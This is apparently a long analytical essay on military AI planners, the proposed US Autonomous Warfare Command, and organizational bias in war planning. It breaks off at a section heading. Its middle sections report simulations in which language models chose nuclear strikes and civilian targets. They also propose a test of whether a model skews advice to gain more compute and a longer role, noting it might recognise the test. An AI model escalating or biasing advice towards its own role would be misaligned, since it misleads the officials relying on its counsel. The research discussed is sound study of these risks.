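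The people and firms around an AI planner could largely decide what it recommends, without falsifying anything, by choosing the measure it uses. The mission of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, as Vincent reports it, includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that are worth more than the weapons spent on them. Suppose an AI planner ranks ways of destroying a radar by cost per success. A $50,000 drone that works one time in four costs $200,000 per radar destroyed, while a $1 million missile that works nine times in ten costs about $1.1 million, so the planner recommends drones. But if the radar has to be destroyed tonight and only four drones are in range, the chance that at least one works is about 68 per cent, against 90 per cent for a single missile, so a planner that ranked by chance of success would recommend the missile.

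### The people that automation needs

A highly automated force might still have many people around it. Jon Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, distinguishes substitutes, which replace a job, from complements, the other work that a new technology makes more valuable. Cars replaced horse-drawn carriages, but only because people also built roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Commercial AI's complements include plentiful data, many chances to train and a legal order that companies obey. All three are much scarcer in war. Lindsay therefore expects armies that adopt AI to become more bureaucratic, because they have to create some of this order themselves.

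He takes much of his evidence from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated defence against nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from a panel advising the programme. He argued that its programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions. Other military software had become reliable because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew out to ships by helicopter, and left debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile defence battle would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for such repairs.

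It is reasonable to infer that more supporting staff would mean more parochialism, because every data office and test centre has a head, a budget and people hoping for promotion. The US Army already has a speciality for warrant officers who maintain robotics skills and teach them to soldiers, and the Pentagon is planning further career fields. Anyone who argues that parochialism would end with human careers therefore has to account for the careers that automation creates.

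But Lindsay wrote in 2023, and AI agents can now also do some of the complementary work, such as writing and repairing software. If agents take over most of that work, fewer people will have a stake in the force, though those who remain would still control its budget.

### Buying expertise and losing control

Most of the people who know how to build these systems work for companies. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that a government can't have both the most capable suppliers and the most control over them. Strict rules slow the companies down, and replacing them with government engineers loses much of their expertise. A company under too little control may do poor work, build things the government doesn't want, or let a rival state get the technology.

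Johansen and Kruck expect governments to choose among four approaches, depending on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other powers is.

| | Moderate rivalry | Strong rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | Build expertise jointly with companies | Build expertise inside the government |
| **Rapid technological change** | Rely on light, mostly voluntary rules | Impose strict rules and enforce them |

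They find that the United States has tried all four in recent decades because each one left officials dissatisfied. By late 2026 both pressures were strong, so the theory would predict strict rules. Yet in October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away", according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). This could count against the theory, but it could also be another swing between approaches, and because the theory predicts such swings, a single one is hard to use as a refutation.

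The trade-off also affects the advice governments get about what to buy. Hegseth has started Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that is supposed to identify gaps in American capabilities and propose solutions. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* names the project's leaders as Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. Musk and Luckey probably know more about the technology than most officials, but their companies could profit from filling some of the gaps they might find. Their report is due on 28 January 2027. If the Pentagon later used the report to set the goals of an AI planning system, the companies' view of war would become part of the system's advice, even if the model itself had no preference about who won the contracts.

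Companies can also gain power after a sale, because a military that depends on a supplier can't easily replace it. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted a say in how the military used its models. *Bundeswehr erkennt KI-Risiko*, by Buschhaus and Stenglin, reports that Vice Admiral Thomas Daum rejects software from the American company Palantir because the German armed forces want to keep control of their own systems. The armed forces plan to commission a German or European alternative, although NATO already uses Palantir's product. The article also reports that satellite reconnaissance from one of Musk's companies stopped working properly in Ukraine in the autumn of 2026, and Russian drones got through to Ukrainian cities. Ukraine could not fix the problem itself, whatever the cause.

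### From drone group to four-star command

The Autonomous Warfare Command is the main current example of an institution forming around autonomous weapons. It is evidence about the people who buy and use these weapons, and only indirectly about AI systems that write plans.

In late 2025 the Pentagon set up a small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, to speed up the development of drones and other uncrewed systems. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the administration asked for nearly $54 billion for 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. Verkkouutiset's Finnish article *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* ("The US seems to be founding a new service") put the request at $54.6 billion and compared it with the $57.2 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

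The roughly 240-fold increase makes the group look bigger than it is. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request covered all of the department's uncrewed efforts, including training and maintenance, so part of the increase probably comes from a change in how the department groups its spending. Only $16.9 billion of the request would buy uncrewed systems. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defences against drones, and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack. The increase is still very large, since the Pentagon had asked for $500 million for 2025 for Replicator, the programme that the group absorbed.

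The Senate Armed Services Committee then proposed a new robotics command in its defence policy bill, a summary of which it released on 11 June 2026, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reported. Section 917 would let the Pentagon create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. Around the end of June, Hegseth put the drone group and several related offices under one manager, who reports to the deputy secretary.

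Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money, purchasing and careers that normally belong to the army, navy and air force. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth chose Owen West, who ran the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, to prepare the command in an effort called Project Agincourt. The day after Hegseth's announcement, the acting Army secretary also ordered the Army to create a command for autonomous systems.

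In mid-October Hegseth asked for about $50 billion to support the new command. He also justified the command by arguing that spending so much so quickly required one of this kind.

West and Strasiser set the timetable in a memo of 30 November. Project Agincourt was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and confer with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December. The Pentagon was to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, they wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

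The memo describes how the executive could go ahead without waiting for Congress. Hegseth is a civilian, so this would not be a case of officers escaping civilian control. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create such a command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the powers over budgets and purchasing may need a new law.

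### Doubts about money and forces

Congress had not approved the money by early December. The $50 billion was part of a $350 billion request that the administration hoped to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The House had passed a budget resolution with $60 billion for defence, mostly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding*, 2026). In November, Senate appropriators offered the drone group an additional $3 billion through the regular budget (MeriTalk, *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).

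It is unclear how much the administration wants. Military Times treats the $50 billion as separate from the $53.6 billion in the budget request, while MeriTalk lists the $53.6 billion as part of the reconciliation package. The two figures probably refer to the same money.

The command also has no forces yet. John Ferrari, a retired general, complained that none of the officials presenting the plan in October knew how to build such a thing. Mark Cancian of CSIS said that combatant commands usually operate forces, whereas this one seems meant mainly to buy equipment. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*, which relays both men's remarks from Defense One, reports that Cancian would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them over to the services. An agency that hands over its systems would have less reason to seek new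 missions, although it could still defend its budget.

### Who would lobby for what

Critics of the Senate's proposal predicted parochialism before Hegseth's announcement, and his plan gives the command at least as much power over purchasing as the Senate's. In Responsible Statecraft's *Critics slam idea to create US combatant command for robots*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicts that such a command would "act as a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems", much as the Navy pushes for naval spending. Gary Sampson, a retired Marine intelligence officer, expects it to have the same incentives as other commands to widen its mission. He adds that when a headquarters closes, its people and interests tend to move elsewhere.

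These are predictions about a command that doesn't exist, and several of the critics work for organizations that favour a smaller military or fewer wars. People with a different outlook also oppose the command. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which studies airpower and receives money from weapons contractors, warns that a central command would make drones less responsive to the commanders who need them.

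Supporters reply that the existing services are the parochial ones. At the October event, Hegseth complained that costly weapons and bureaucracy left no "opening for any new innovations or new investments or new entrants" (Defense Daily, *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense*, 2026). If pilots run an air force and ship captains run a navy, drones are likely to be funded last when money is short, and a separate command would give them a defender. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has suggested that if Congress refuses the money, the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*). The services that own those weapons would be unlikely to offer them up.

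The claim that the services underfund drones is only partly convincing. In December 2025 the Army announced that it would spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $3,000 each. The purchase covers many drones but is small by Pentagon standards, so it can be used as evidence for or against the claim.

Both sides therefore assume that organizations favour their own tools, but they disagree about which bias is worse. A single command could also weaken the rivalry between services that helps civilians notice either bias.

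### The Special Operations Command precedent

The powers that Hegseth wants resemble those of US Special Operations Command, which directs forces such as the Army's Green Berets and the Navy SEALs. After a failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, many in Congress concluded that the services were neglecting these forces. In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring a separate command, over the Pentagon's objections, and the command began work the following year. It received its own budget line and the power to buy equipment specific to special operations, while the services kept paying salaries and supplying ordinary equipment. Although it isn't a service, it operates much like one because it also trains its forces and monitors their careers.

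This history partly supports the advocates of a drone command, because protected money did help a neglected kind of force. It also supports the critics, because the command's budget grew several times over in the decade after the attacks of September 2001, and it took on a larger role in planning against terrorism. But presidents were then fighting long wars and wanted more raids, so the growth can't simply be attributed to lobbying.

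The analogy is also imperfect, because Congress organized Special Operations Command around a kind of mission, and the new command would be organized around a kind of tool. An officer responsible for rescuing hostages can do his job by recommending drones, soldiers or a negotiated release, but an officer responsible for drones weakens the case for his own command if he keeps finding that other weapons work better. This difference makes the critics' prediction more plausible than the precedent alone does.

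### When both kinds of bias combine

People who expect the AI itself to have drives can accept nearly all of this and still think it incomplete. If commanders copy the systems that bring in more work, a biased system can spread without having any goal of its own. Its bias would help increase the command's budget, which would help the system spread further and leave the command little reason to look for the error. Officers could then use the system as the kind of excuse that Brooks expects civilians to suspect.

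An experiment could separate the two influences by testing each of two AI models with two sets of goals, one written by neutral analysts and the other by a drone command. For example, the first model might recommend drones in 50 of 100 planning problems with the neutral goals and in 60 with the command's, while the second might recommend them in 60 with the neutral goals. If the two influences add together, the second model should reach about 70 with the command's goals. A result of 90 would suggest that they reinforce each other. If both models gave the same answers whenever they had the same goals, the people setting those goals would be the better explanation for the recommendations.

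### Ordinary oversight

If the interests belong to people and firms, civilians already have most of the tools they need. Legislatures decide budgets, confirm commanders and set rules for contracts. They also have some experience of doubting generals who say they need more of the forces they command.

Under the administration's request, the drone group could take up to five years to spend its nearly $54 billion, which would leave Congress fewer chances to withhold money after poor results. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues for steady annual increases over "one-time infusions of cash alone". Annual funding would give senators a regular check, but it would also make the command more permanent, because people come to defend a budget line that returns every year.

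Competition between suppliers would limit the influence of any one company. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026), the Senate bill that funds the Space Force restricts contracts awarded without competition, after the committee objected to two such SpaceX contracts worth $4.16 billion and $2.29 billion. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Ryan welcomes closer work between soldiers and companies but notes that it still needs safeguards against corruption.

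Someone outside the robotics command should probably run its operational tests. The Senate's proposal would give the command authority over them, much as the German staff ran its own war games in 1912. Contracts for planning software could also require the supplier to disclose what the system maximizes and who chose that goal. Officials could then run the same planning question through a competitor's system.

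Congress can do little of this unless companies answer its questions. A news brief beside Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* reports that President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with it on them. The administration, which wants the new command, would therefore have a say in what Congress learns from the command's suppliers.

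## Do AI models lean towards escalation and attack?

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models run invented countries through 14-day crises, and every model escalated (described in Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). The same year Lamparth and colleagues found that models in a US–China war game could be more aggressive than national-security experts, although the models' answers shifted with details of the scenario (described in Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). Newer experiments have produced both frequent nuclear strikes and near-total restraint, sometimes from the same model.

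### How often models escalate

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved.

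At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the simulation's random accidents turned lesser strikes or threats by GPT-5.2 into full-scale war.

The models also never chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, even when they were losing badly. They did sometimes reduce the violence, and in about 7 per cent of choices they returned to the starting position.

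Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's rules partly explain it. The side that took the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided who won. A small concession can persuade the other side to stop in a real crisis, but in this game it mostly gave the other side more territory, and a model could learn that from the earlier turns.

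Jensen and colleagues found far less nuclear use in a much larger test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which country the model was advising, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common, and the two nuclear options together made up between 8 per cent (ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM) of a model's answers. Gemini was the most likely to choose no escalation and also the most likely to choose nuclear use, so it is difficult to rank the models from peaceful to warlike.

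Touchent got nearly the opposite result in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). Nine models advised a country that could destroy a non-nuclear rival without facing retaliation. The country could be losing, level or winning. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, so each model chose only the final move, on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (launch). Touchent ran each model 30 times in every combination of situation and language. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in each combination, including those where its side was about to win.

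GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues: single decisions in a crisis | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Payne: games without a deadline | 17 per cent of games |
| Payne: games with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent: last move against a defenceless rival | 93 to 100 per cent of runs |

The figures measure different things, and a 20-turn game gives a model many more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Even so, a minister who had seen only one of these experiments would badly misjudge how the model behaves in the others.

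Models also differ in how often they choose civilian targets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, and Drinkall's average casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are older models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave.

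### Deadlines, languages and wording

Deadlines made the largest difference in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne suspects that training on human ratings taught the model to be restrained, but that pressure can overcome this restraint. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training data.

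He also treats the change as evidence against theories that explain behaviour by a state's situation, because the two sides' military strength was the same with and without a deadline. But a deadline is part of a state's situation, since a losing country can wait for its luck to change in an open-ended war but has little to lose by gambling on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that he built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story.

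Payne's comparison between models is better evidence that escalation depends on which model is playing. In a scenario about defending an alliance, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in the same scenario, and neither side went beyond nuclear posturing. This compares only one game with another, and Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

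Touchent found that the language of the prompt could matter as much as the military position. When its side was winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and never in Japanese. The rates were 93 per cent in English and 17 per cent in Japanese when the sides were level, and 97 and 90 per cent when its side was losing. Gemini Pro 3.1, when winning, launched in 53 per cent of runs in English and 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

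In a further test, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt and a winning position, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. But Sonnet had launched in only 40 per cent of runs without any instruction about reasoning, so telling it to reason in the language of its prompt more than doubled the launch rate. That is hard to reconcile with a stable tendency to use or avoid nuclear weapons.

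Touchent attributes the Japanese results to the memory of the atomic bombings in Japanese writing. When reasoning in Japanese, Sonnet often mentioned moral consequences and millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. The explanation is plausible, but no model referred to Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Japan's history also can't explain why French, too, reduced Sonnet's launch rate to zero when its side was winning, or why it raised Gemini Pro's to 100 per cent.

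The wording of a prompt also affects escalation within a single language. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), Adl and Williams had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. They counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance as escalation. In the English games, escalation made up 10.7 per cent of actions with a neutral prompt, 10.9 per cent with a prompt that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and 28.6 per cent with a prompt that presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more with the coercion prompt, although the increase for Claude Opus 4.7 was very small.

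The data should be treated with some caution, because Adl and Williams's archive mixes real games with output from a program that only imitated the models. They classify 2,185 of the 2,572 English games as real, and none of the Danish or Chinese ones, so the study supports no conclusion about language. The doubtful games make up 15 per cent of the English sample, so if they were equally common under each prompt, they could not account for the whole 18-percentage-point rise in escalation. The coercive prompt also changed the situation as well as the tone. In it, the country learns that its strongest ally may try to take its territory, which is a good reason to respond more forcefully.

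In Jensen and colleagues' test, the country a model was advising affected its choices more than what the scenario said was at stake. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points at most. Some of the differences between countries may be sensible, because countries' nuclear policies differ. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional invasion. In a sample of answers the researchers read closely, a quarter of those written for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

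The same model also gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. This inconsistency seems more like confusion than self-interest.

### How easily escalation falls

Elbaum and Panter tried to reduce escalation with changes that any user could make. They used a version of Rivera and colleagues' war game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. Each country chose from 27 actions a day, each scored from −2 for peaceful steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter ran each version ten times.

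Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent, from 6.37 to 3.33. At the original temperature, asking the model to write private notes about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear attacks. Asking it to think about balancing objectives and risks reduced the score by 28 per cent, and giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by 8 per cent.

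The temperature result suggests that some of the escalation was nearly accidental. One nuclear attack adds as many points to the escalation score as thirty of the most peaceful actions take away, so a model that occasionally picks an unlikely action can score high without favouring violence. Lowering the temperature makes such choices rarer.

The effect of the private notes also suggests that the tendency is not an entrenched interest. Mistral-7B changed its behaviour after a short request to think about de-escalation, whereas the German general staff rigged a war game rather than reconsider its plan. If a bias towards escalation served a model's goals, we might expect the model to write the notes and then escalate anyway.

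Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but they tested only one small model in one scenario, which is far too little evidence for that conclusion. Escalation also rose over the 14 days in every version they tracked, although on the last day it was about 40 per cent lower with the low temperature or the de-escalation notes than without them.

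If a model's tendency to escalate is easy to reduce, it may also be easy to increase. Touchent's prompt told the models that their leaders expected them to win, and it did not mention civilians. An officer who wanted support for an aggressive plan could write a similar prompt, and might not notice that he had influenced the answer. This fits the view that institutional interests would still belong to the people around the machines.

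### What the experiments leave out

Many of these designs encourage dramatic behaviour. Payne's models played either a young president under pressure to look strong or an unpredictable premier fond of dramatic gestures. Payne argues that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This is reasonable evidence that the roles didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show how the models would behave without such roles. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. The high launch rates therefore come from a setting chosen to avoid refusals, although refusing is also a kind of restraint.

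Most of the experiments also lack a matched human comparison. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but no government since 1945 has made decisions under his game's scoring rules. People playing the same game, with no real cities at risk, might also use nuclear weapons often. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the models' either, partly because experts disagree so much that a useful comparison would need a large and varied group. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but the models were older.

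None of the experiments measures preferences about budgets, the kind of forces a country should build, or its standing doctrine, which is the largest gap in the evidence on parochialism. Escalation can serve a defensive aim. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes to make the enemy halt, which is compatible with a goal of only holding a line.

Rivera and colleagues' models did build up arms, but they did so for imaginary countries and gained nothing from it themselves. Jensen and colleagues come closest to testing a choice about forces when they ask whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. At least 99 per cent of every model's answers were against it, which would be unlikely if models simply favoured bigger arsenals.

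GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with agreements in about 70 per cent of answers to the researchers' arms-control questions. This seems to suggest the opposite, but at least some of the refusals probably came from the lack of a middle option, since the only choices were to cooperate or not. When the researchers reran a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions attached.

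### Interest, strategy or culture?

Culture fits these results best of the theories in the earlier table of predictions. Jensen and colleagues gave every model the same scenarios and found significant differences in escalation between 27 of the 28 pairs of models. The effects of language and the models' use of a country's known nuclear policy also suggest that models repeat ideas from their training text.

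But this is a much looser culture than French officers' shared beliefs about conscripts. A language model is trained on writing by generals, pacifists, historians and novelists, and a small change in the prompt can alter which of them it resembles. If a military trained a model heavily on its own manuals, the model's advice might become more consistent and more like a real doctrine, but these experiments didn't test that.

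Strategy also explains some of the results. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of cases when its side was losing and never when it was level or winning. GPT-5.2's change under deadlines makes sense for a player facing certain defeat. Strategy explains less well why several models destroyed a rival they were already beating, although launching guaranteed a win under Touchent's rules, and a model told to win was given no reason to hold back.

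These experiments did not test institutional interest, because no model stood to gain computing power, independence or a longer time in service from its advice. The results are evidence against the idea that models already have a fixed drive to escalate, but much weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, which never clearly implied a preference for attack.

### A test of self-interest

A stricter experiment could build on the earlier idea of changing which plan benefits the model by making defence the better choice while attack would enlarge the model's own role. Suppose a country has to protect a mountain border for the next ten years. The researchers would first run a defensive plan and an offensive plan through a combat simulation many times to establish which works better. The defensive plan might hold the border in 80 per cent of runs and the offensive plan in 60 per cent, at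 the same cost.

The offensive plan would need constant route planning and target selection, so the model would get four times as much computing power and a permanent staff role. The defensive plan would rely on mines, trenches and reserves that officers could direct themselves, so the army would stop using the model once the plan was written. The model would receive the simulation results, but only a staffing annex would state what each plan meant for the model's future.

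The researchers would then change who benefits from attack. In one version, attack would give the model the larger role. In another, it would give that role to a different company's model, and in a third, neither plan would affect any AI system. If the model recommended attack more often only when it would gain the role itself, that would be good evidence of self-interest. If it did so whenever any AI system would gain the role, it might favour plans that use AI, perhaps because it was trained on enthusiastic writing about them. If it recommended attack equally often in all three versions, that would again suggest a learned habit.

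The experiment could also measure how strong the bias is by gradually reducing the advantage of defence, from 80 per cent against 60 to 70 against 60, and so on. A model with no bias should recommend defence until the two plans are equal. If it switched to attack when attack was ten points worse, it would be accepting a ten-point higher risk of losing the border in return for a larger role. A bias this mild would not show up in a game about nuclear war.

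Because models answer the same question differently from run to run, each version would need many runs. With 200 runs of each, a rise in recommendations for attack from 10 to 20 per cent would be unlikely to be chance. The researchers should also vary the wording and the language, and leave out threatening leaders, countdowns and instructions to win. Even then, a model might recognize the test. A model that showed no bias in a single session might also behave differently after months of running a real headquarters, so a reassuring result would be weaker evidence than a worrying one.

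Human officers should do the same task. Some could come from artillery units that would grow under the offensive plan, and others from engineer units that would grow under the defensive one. Snyder and Van Evera had to infer officers' motives from war plans, letters and memoirs, often decades later. This experiment would show directly how far officers' advice follows the interests of their branch, and whether a model's advice follows its own interests more or less closely.

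## Would automation make war plans more rigid or less?

A country can end up in a war that neither its officers nor its AI systems pushed for, because by the time its leaders change their minds, the army is carrying out a plan that nobody knows how to alter. Critics of the 1914 war plans have attacked their rigidity as well as their offensive content. An AI staff might solve this problem by writing a new plan in minutes, but it could also carry out much of the old plan before a minister had read the first report.

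### Why organizations rely on routines

A standard operating procedure is a routine that an organization prepares for a given situation. Fire brigades have them so that crews don't have to decide at the scene who connects the hose. Armies need them more than most organizations because thousands of people who have never met must act together while tired, frightened and sometimes out of contact with headquarters. But a routine fits the situation its writers imagined, which may not be the one that occurs.

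*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) builds a theory of government on this observation. Its organizational-process model treats government action as the output of large organizations following their routines, and only partly as a choice by leaders. Leaders can start or disrupt a routine, but they can't easily get an organization to do something it hasn't prepared for, so its current behavior is the best guide to what it will do next.

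Allison developed the theory in *Essence of Decision* (1971), a book about the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Soviet Union had shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but its troops built the launch sites in the open, using a layout that American analysts already knew from photographs of sites in the Soviet Union. The troops did little to camouflage the sites until President Kennedy announced the discovery. The anti-aircraft missiles that might have kept American spy planes away were not ready when work on the launch sites began.

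This makes little sense as one person's plan. Allison argues that different organizations did the shipping and the building. The rocket forces had never needed to hide their sites inside the Soviet Union, so they built them in Cuba as they always had. However, Soviet participants later recalled that a survey mission had told Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. If so, bad information may explain part of what Allison attributes to routine.

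Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, conclude that Allison's models need substantial reformulation, partly because an organization can combine simple routines to produce complex and flexible behaviour. A staff that can use or omit each of ten routines has 1,024 possible responses. On this view, an organization is rigid when it has few routines or can't recombine them quickly. Computers are good at recombining routines, so automation could make war plans less rigid.

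### The Kaiser's request

On the afternoon of 1 August 1914, shortly after Wilhelm II signed Germany's mobilization order, a telegram from his ambassador in London suggested that Britain might stay neutral and keep France out of the war. Wilhelm told the younger Moltke, his chief of staff, that they could now simply send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. He told the Kaiser that the existing deployment plan had taken a year of work, and that insisting on the change would produce a disorderly mass of armed men without supplies. Wilhelm replied that Moltke's uncle, the elder Moltke, would have given a different answer.

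Most of this comes from Moltke's own later account. Wilhelm did stop part of the operation. He ordered a division to stay out of Luxembourg, and when a small party was found to have already crossed the border, a second party went to bring it back. Late that night Wilhelm received a telegram from George V explaining that there had been a misunderstanding, and told Moltke to do as he liked.

After the war General Hermann von Staab, who had run the staff's railway section, disputed Moltke's answer. He published charts to show that he could have moved four of the seven western armies east by 15 August and left three to hold the west. Staab was defending his department's reputation, and even if the trains had arrived on time, the troops might not have been able to fight. Still, the staff had updated a separate plan for an eastern deployment every year until 1913. Germany therefore lacked an alternative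 partly because the staff had recently decided to save itself that work.

Russia's generals similarly told Nicholas II that mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone would wreck any later mobilization against Germany. He still cancelled a general mobilization on the evening of 29 July, as officials were about to send out the orders, and gave way only the next day. His chief of staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, evidently thought the plan could still be stopped, since he said that once he had the order again he would smash his telephone so that nobody could call to cancel it.

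The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1991), denies that the plans trapped anyone. He argues that political leaders understood that mobilization would very probably mean war, and that the Russians accepted that risk when they ordered it. This seems right about Russia, but the plans were still dangerous, because Germany had no prepared way to fight Russia without also attacking France.

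In *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), the political scientist Jack Levy examines how routines might lead to war and treats their rigidity as something that needs explaining. Railways explain only part of that rigidity, because generals can also refuse to prepare alternatives and ministers can fail to ask for them. Anyone who blames a routine for a war also has to find a leader who wanted to do something else and couldn't. Kaiser Wilhelm II is probably the best candidate, although he wanted to change course only for one evening, on 1 August 1914.

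### Routines that collide

Routines can also cause trouble by interacting with one another. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared two theories of accidents using the history of American nuclear weapons. One is that organizations can run dangerous technology very safely with enough training, backups and learning from mistakes. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that some accidents are unavoidable where parts interact in complicated ways and each step follows quickly from the last.

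During the Cuban missile crisis, American routines continued while Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated. On 26 October an air base in California went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile over the Pacific, although crews there had been putting nuclear warheads on other missiles. The next day an American spy plane on a routine flight to collect air samples near the North Pole lost its way and flew over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, which carried nuclear air-to-air missiles under the alert procedures, took off from Alaska to bring it home. The sampling flights and the alert each made sense alone, but nobody had considered what might happen if a sampling flight went off course during an alert.

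Safety measures can interact badly too. On 25 October a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a linked base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm that sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer stopped the aircraft by driving onto the runway.

Sagan finds that this history supports Perrow's theory better than the optimistic one. An optimist can fairly reply that none of these incidents led to a nuclear explosion. But the officer in Wisconsin had time to reach his car, and software that reacted in seconds would not have given him that time.

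### What faster planning would change

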